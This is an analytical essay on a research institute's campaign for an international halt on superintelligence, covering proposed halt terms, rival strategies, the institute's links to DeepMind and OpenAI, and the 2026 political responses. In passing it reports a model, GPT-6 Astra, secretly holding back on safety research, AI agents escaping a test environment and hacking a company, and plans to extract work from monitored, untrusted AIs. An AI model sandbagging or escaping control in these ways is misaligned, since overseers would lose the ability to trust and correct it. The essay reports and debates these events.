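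The condition about alignment is hard to reconcile with the institute's argument that people get only one try. During a halt, researchers could succeed for years with AI systems too weak to take over, and by that argument no record of such successes could prove that the halt should end. The record would be much better evidence than anyone has now, but people would still have to rely on reasoning to judge the step to systems strong enough to take over.

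Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people to make that judgement, so they would use the halt to enhance human intelligence. If Yudkowsky is right that today's researchers can't recognise real progress on alignment, they might spend another thirty years producing similar work. People with much better judgement might notice their mistakes.

Most routes to enhancement would take decades. Children whose parents chose or edited their genes would need more than twenty years to grow up and learn the subject. Nobody yet knows how to copy a mind into a computer. Smarter people would also be better at inventing algorithms that make the compute cap useless, so the limits on research would have to restrain them too. None of the governance team's suggested conditions for ending the halt requires enhancement, and the team would presumably be satisfied if ordinary people solved alignment first.

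### The price of waiting

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help an authoritarian government, since it centralises chips and monitors researchers. They answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The agreement would instead give control to two governments, which is safer in that each can check the other. But no other country would have a vote, and a government could misuse its new powers at home without breaking the agreement.

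The halt would also delay whatever good superintelligence could do. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that the delay could become permanent. On this view, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money. A pause would frighten them off, and progress would then depend on slow improvements in chips. The institute's draft agreement would also restrict research on better AI chips, so even that progress would mostly stop.

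Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of worry hard to understand. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would be so valuable. She compares those who worry to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little.

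Whether she is right depends on the odds of extinction and on how long the halt lasts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would end death at once, and that a halt would remove all the danger. A twenty-year halt would then mean 1.2 billion deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. If superintelligence built now had a 90% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 7.2 billion lives, and the halt would clearly be worth it. At a 10% chance, the expected loss would be 800 million, so a five-year halt would save lives but a twenty-year halt would not. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify their plan. For a halt that lasts decades, that is true only if superintelligence would save far fewer lives than assumed here, or if one also counts the people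 who would never be born after an extinction. Many people do count them, which makes the case for waiting strong even at much lower odds.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI could do the alignment research quickly. OpenAI once had a team with this aim, and automating alignment research is a major focus of Anthropic's alignment work. If a thousand people would need fifty years to solve alignment, a hundred thousand equally capable AI systems could do it in six months, as long as they could divide up the work. In some versions of the plan, the AIs don't have to be trustworthy, because people would closely monitor and restrict them while still getting useful work from them.

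Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are now, but they call it an "irresponsible gamble". An AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while a more capable one might solve it but would be more dangerous. They also doubt that developers could be confident that the AI was either on their side or under their control. GPT-6 Astra, which secretly held back on safety research, is a good later example of this problem.

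The two plans conflict less than they did in 2025. The agreement would let people keep using the models that exist when it begins, and those models are now much better at research. If governments stopped training today, researchers could spend years using current AI on alignment, without a competitor forcing them to build the next model first. But they wouldn't have the stronger models that supporters of using AI for alignment research are mostly counting on.

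### Spending a head start on safety

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that careful companies, their employees and even whole countries should stop building AI whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition and summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

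Alexander supports an international halt, which he calls Plan A, but he doesn't expect it to happen. He therefore thinks a large part of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, which he wants to preserve. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment would get as far ahead as they could, then use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it only when a less careful rival was about to overtake them. If the careful people quit the leading companies, or those companies stop alone, careless companies will take the lead.

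An example with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if it did. Suppose also that a campaign for careful companies to stop at once would raise the chance of a halt to 15%, but lower the chance of surviving without one by a quarter.

| Chance of surviving without a halt | Overall chance before the campaign | Overall chance after it |
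|---|---|---|
| 40%, falling to 30% | 45% | 39% |
| 4%, falling to 3% | 13% | 16% |

The campaign does harm if Plan C has a decent chance of working, and does good if Plan C is nearly hopeless. The institute's leaders think it is nearly hopeless. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that so much depends on Plan C, but he doubts that such campaigns hurt the plan much. He thinks reasonable ones may even help it.

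The institute's draft is a version of Plan A and does not ask anyone to stop alone. Scher and colleagues agree with Alexander that stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States did so, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This estimate also counts against Plan C, because the leading American company would have at most about six months to spend on safety before a Chinese company caught up, and less if an American rival was closer behind.

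Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In a better form, one company would stop research on making AI more capable and move those staff to alignment and to its products. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training. That would limit what it lost by going first, though it might be hard to tell whether the others had really followed.

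Vitalik Buterin, one of the institute's largest donors, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of some American technologists. In both, a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore get the dangerous technology before anyone else. Alexander replied that his first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most careful companies arrange among themselves (quoted in Pace, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026).

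### Keeping every option open

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, published a different strategy in September 2026. Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*. RAND thinks nobody knows enough yet to commit to one plan, so the United States should pay to keep several available. RAND calls this "freedom of action". The government would invest in AI safety, learn where the world's computing power is, develop the means to verify agreements, modernise its security agencies and prepare for emergencies.

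RAND's researchers compared seven pure strategies. One is a verifiable worldwide halt, much like the one the institute proposes. The others include American dominance, building superintelligence jointly with China, and letting companies compete. The bleakest, meant for use if everything else has failed, is to set up scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people might hold out against AI.

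Much of what RAND wants to buy would also be part of an off switch, so an official could build the tools for tracking chips without choosing between RAND and the institute. They differ on what to do in the meantime. RAND would let AI advance while keeping its options open, but the institute thinks the option to halt gets worse every year, because there are more chips to find, algorithms need fewer of them, and at some point a model too dangerous to run will already exist. RAND also wants the United States to keep its lead over other countries, while Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give it up.

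### The facts in dispute

RAND lists five uncertainties that should decide between strategies, and the institute claims to know the answer to most of them. It thinks that the danger is near, that people could not safely live alongside a superintelligence built with present methods, and that governments could restrain AI if they understood the risk. Alexander shares much of the fear, but he is less hopeful than the institute about governments and more hopeful about how much a careful company could achieve in a few months. People who want AI to do alignment research are counting on a stage at which it is clever enough to solve the problem but still too weak to take over. The institute doubts that such a stage exists or would last long enough.

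Governments could test ways of verifying a halt before they commit to one. Scher and colleagues suggest funding small trials now, using satellite data or information that is already public. The American and Chinese governments could go further and let inspectors practise on a few data centres in each other's countries, to find out how easily an owner could fool them. Such trials would not show whether either government would agree to stop, and nobody can test the institute's claim about alignment so easily.

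## Did the institute speed up the race, and has its campaign slowed it?

DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that such an agreement would have to stop, both owe something to the institute, though not any technology. The institute's own attempts to build AI, from Flare to OpenCog, probably didn't change how soon anyone will build a superintelligence. It affected the pace mainly by introducing people to one another and convincing some of them that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else.

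### DeepMind's first investor

Thiel first gave to the institute in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched $100,000 of other people's donations. He joined its board of advisers that February, and Timelines counts him and his foundation as important funders until 2015.

Shane Legg's ties were about as old. He had worked for Goertzel around 2000, and in 2008 the institute's Canadian affiliate gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence". In August 2010 he and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. They were looking for money to start DeepMind, a company that would build general AI, a goal few investors took seriously. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose venture firm put in about $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first large investor. Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's donors, invested too. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

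The institute's introduction of Hassabis and Legg to Thiel is the best-documented case of it speeding anything up. But they had decided to build general AI before they met him, and without the introduction they might have found the money elsewhere, though probably later and perhaps not enough of it.

### The reasoning behind OpenAI

The institute is linked to OpenAI through its ideas. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew heavily on Yudkowsky's work, alarmed Elon Musk, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good if somebody other than Google did it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December, with Thiel among its backers.

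Altman's reasoning closely resembles the institute's own plan from the 2000s. If nobody can stop AI, and the first superintelligence will decide everything, then careful people have to build it first. But only one group can be first, so two groups that accept this argument and don't trust each other will race. This has happened more than once. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and Tallinn led its first round of investment.

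According to Timelines, one of those founders, Dario Amodei, was on the 2011 phone call that began a long exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the institute's work. This shows that he knew of the institute's arguments ten years before he co-founded Anthropic, but not that they led him to found it.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". His reasons were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

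The events of 2010 support the second reason, and Altman has first-hand knowledge of the third because he helped make the decision. But the people who made neural networks work have a much better claim to "more than anyone else", and Altman was probably teasing a man who thought OpenAI might kill everyone.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

Well-financed companies would have competed over neural networks even without Yudkowsky's writing. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. That December Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against one another for the three men's new company, and Google won at $44 million. Of the four bidders, only DeepMind had benefited from the institute. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer.

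The race might have gone more slowly without DeepMind and OpenAI, because they were unusually willing to spend money on general AI before anyone could sell it. By the estimate in the institute's own draft agreement, algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds a year. Suppose nobody in 2022 had been willing to spend $100 million on training a single language model. At that rate, the same model would have cost roughly $33 million in 2023, $11 million in 2024 and $4 million in 2025, even with no improvement in chips. Dozens of companies could have paid $4 million. Some of the progress came from DeepMind and OpenAI themselves, so the cost would have fallen more slowly without them. But even if it had only halved each year, the model would have cost about $6 million by 2026.

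On these numbers, the institute's influence could have brought the race forward by a few years, but is unlikely to have done so by decades. Even a few years would be serious for an organisation that gave up on its research because time was short. But without the institute, fewer people would have used the extra years to work on alignment, because it had done much to interest people in the problem. Nobody can say with confidence which effect was larger.

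Yudkowsky blames the people who founded OpenAI. He has written on Twitter that nothing else Musk has done could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances, because it wrecked a new spirit of cooperation among researchers. On this account, his warning was sound and his listeners drew the wrong conclusion from it. But their conclusion was understandable, since he had reached much the same one himself in 2008. Musk and Altman disagreed with him mainly about who should build superintelligence and how much theory they would need first.

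The institute later became secretive about its research, but its mathematics had never been of much use to careless developers. Its conferences and its arguments about how much superintelligence would matter had already reached the people who went on to start the AI companies.

### The community around it

LessWrong and the institute's conferences also produced a community whose members now work both for the companies and for groups that want to restrain those companies. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how such a community sustains itself. Members meet on web forums, give one another career advice, make forecasts about AI and compete for prizes. These activities recruit people and produce the claims that the recruits later defend, and members take those claims with them when they move into companies, universities and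 government.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are more hostile. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace both the ambition to build general AI and the fear of it to one group of related ideas, which includes transhumanism and effective altruism, the movement to do good as effectively as possible. They connect these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They are right about part of the institute's origins, since Yudkowsky started among the Extropians, and his wish for smarter humans gives the comparison some basis. But parents choosing to have a cleverer child is very different from a state sterilising people. The origin of an idea is also poor evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

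The angriest recent account is Duncan (2026), a personal essay in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Its portrait of the community opens with a ceremony in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people attended, including employees of AI organisations. A 28-person choir sang while the chandeliers dimmed one at a time, and the organiser, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, told the room he didn't think they were going to make it. Duncan also describes psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. He thinks people asked to trust the community's warnings need to know who is making them.

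Some of this criticism of the institute is unfair. The splinter group had turned against the institute and the Center for Applied Rationality well before the deaths, and in 2019 police arrested four people who were protesting at one of the Center's events. Holding ceremonies about a belief also doesn't show that the belief is false. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who built their careers in universities outside this community, became alarmed as well.

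If twenty people learned to fear AI from the same essays and then spent years talking to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty strangers. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and Buck Shlegeris's of 20% come from two different organisations, but both men used to work at the institute, so the estimates are less independent than they look. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writes that a 10% chance of extinction from rushing to superintelligence has "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences supports that claim better than the two estimates do. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most of them had no connection to Berkeley, although AI Impacts, which ran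 the survey, had once been the institute's own project.

Other critics think the warnings are advertising. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products sound more powerful and distracts from more ordinary harms. At one of Marx's book talks, Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. He nevertheless assumes that the researchers mean what they say.

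Jacob Coxon's resignation supports him. Coxon, who had worked on training large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public note saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan says he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Someone who was only promoting the company is unlikely to have done that. Sincere fear can still be good publicity for an AI company, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of existential risk while describing a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. The institute, though, has no AI product that such publicity would help sell.

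The institute does have rich donors, the subject of Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. Critics quoted in the debate over this funding see a coordinated campaign of "doomerism". Moskovitz gave the institute $10 million, and the institute announced the gift itself. On the other side, cryptocurrency and AI political committees spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, according to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. That is more than thirty times the institute's total spending in 2025.

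### What the book did

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. That ranking reflects one week's sales relative to other books, so it is a poor measure of how many people eventually read it. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reports that the institute spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned, and that interviews with the authors had millions of views. The book's endorsers were unusually varied, and included the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

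In the same appeal for money, MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. This is weak evidence, because MIRI was asking for donations and did not name the members, who may only have been polite. MIRI did add that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action.

The one public example is from January 2026, when Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing, recommended it and said that the title told it all. The book was useful to him as a prop, but it hadn't persuaded him, since he had held his view for almost twenty years. In a 2007 speech he had called engineered intelligence perhaps more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons, and described computers helping to design more intelligent computers in a feedback loop. He expected machines to pass human intelligence in about 25 years.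 People who worked on the danger had mostly ruled out politics as a waste of time, and some of them learned of this speech only after the hearing. The episode suggests that the institute could have had an ally in Congress long before it looked for one.

*Today might be my last birthday*, a post by someone who used to think governments could not intervene, gives the book a smaller and more believable role. It lists the book's endorsements, the 2023 statement on extinction and Hinton's Nobel Prize among several things that now make officials easier to reach.

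### Statements, polls and marches

Five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a much stronger demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Bannon and Prince Harry signed. Bourgon had asked the Senate for something very similar in 2023. Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is a benefactor of both organisations. But the Future of Life Institute was campaigning before the institute was, so the resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom.

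The idea has since spread to people with no connection to either. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

On 11 July 2026 protesters marched against AI in San Francisco. OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents at the end of that month, and the news later did much to increase the public opposition that the march had already shown. The institute had decided in 2024 to leave protests to others.

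The largest appeal to the public so far is Team Human, a campaign led by online video makers. *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to sign its call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total, including 83 million for the engineer Mark Rober. Many people subscribe to several channels, however, and subscribing to a channel doesn't mean they have signed the call. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

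The plan resembles the institute's draft agreement. Governments would track AI chips, the United States and China would slow down together, and an international agency would check compliance. But the creators give very different reasons for joining. One signed because AI models had escaped their test environment in July and hacked a company. Another cited the environment and a third cited misinformation, and none of the three mentions a book.

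A coalition like this is easier to build and to satisfy than one that agrees about extinction. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use may be content if the company builds it elsewhere or cools it differently, but the institute considers a data centre equally dangerous wherever it is.

Team Human also cites a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A Future of Life Institute poll from the autumn of 2025 had found that 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe. Both sponsors wanted something like this answer, but the majorities are large enough that a somewhat more neutral question would probably still find one. The polls don't show how many people would keep that opinion if a halt cost them money or let China catch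 up, or how many would base their vote on it.

The 2026 elections provide some evidence about votes. Leading the Future, a political committee funded partly by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, set out with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the committee had gone a quarter without a new donation, and Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a supporter of regulation. Bores lost, but the man who beat him then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" too. The committee even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. After the vote, White found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had backed losers.

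Hashim and Irwin attribute this mostly to the summer's rogue AI incidents and the backlash against them. They also credit employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who helped fund rival committees. The institute can't fund such committees itself, because American charities may not support candidates.

### What governments and companies did

Some politicians now want to ban superintelligent AI, as the institute does, but nobody has enacted such a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and Britain that would do so. The article appeared on the day Coxon resigned, so the bills were not a response to him. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time".

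The American government chose something much milder. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres the same day, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

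He also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress agrees, the institute and anyone else who proposes to prohibit superintelligence will have to explain that they don't mean ordinary AI, such as software that answers questions about passports.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight.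 He did not ask for a halt, though such a framework could one day include one.

The companies' proposals come closer to the institute's concern. On 30 November Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. To measure progress they proposed perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model's perplexity falls from 4 to 2 if the probability it gives each correct next word rises from one in four to one in two.

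Unlike the cap on training compute in the institute's draft, OpenAI's measure is taken from the model itself, so it would reflect gains from better algorithms. But developers can only take it once training is under way. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A shift to reinforcement learning would particularly worry the institute, because GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance grew during that stage of training.

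Anthropic would prefer legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that Amodei has published a second essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which lists five things he thinks a law should include and some steps Anthropic has already taken alone. Under both companies' proposals, developers would keep building more powerful AI, but more carefully, whereas the institute wants them to stop.

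### The campaign or the incidents?

The order of events suggests that the institute deserves little credit for the official action. No government had adopted anything like a halt in the more than ten months between the book's publication and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped. Coxon resigned after the disclosure, and the Accord followed three weeks later. Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to the run of safety failures. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) calls the resignation the latest catalyst for demands in Congress. Duncan counts more than two dozen members who said after Coxon's note that something had to be done. The note drew over a hundred million views in a day.

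The summer's events also count against Soares's old prediction that a warning shot would not change much. Politicians did respond, but so far only with voluntary promises, so he may still be right that governments won't do what he thinks necessary.

The institute's most direct recorded contact with any of these decisions was at the United Nations. In late 2025 Aaron Scher of its governance team spoke on a panel to the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board about how countries could verify an agreement on AI. A year later Guterres asked for independent oversight. But in June 2023, more than two years before the panel, he had already welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

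The institute more plausibly had an indirect influence. It and others had spent years describing machines that work around their makers, so reporters and politicians already had an explanation when the incidents came. The demand for a ban was ready too, and by then it had other advocates. The best known is probably Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, who wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Coxon's colleagues and Amodei had been familiar with such arguments for years. The essays and conferences of fifteen years ago helped to produce the companies, and if the institute also helped to produce this year's warnings from inside them, it probably did so through that same early work.

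None of this has visibly slowed the work. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI presented products meant to let AI act more independently and for longer. Two weeks later, Jack Clark of Anthropic brought forward his forecast for AI that can fully improve itself. According to Hashim and Irwin, he had thought it more likely to become possible in 2028, but now thought 2027 more likely.
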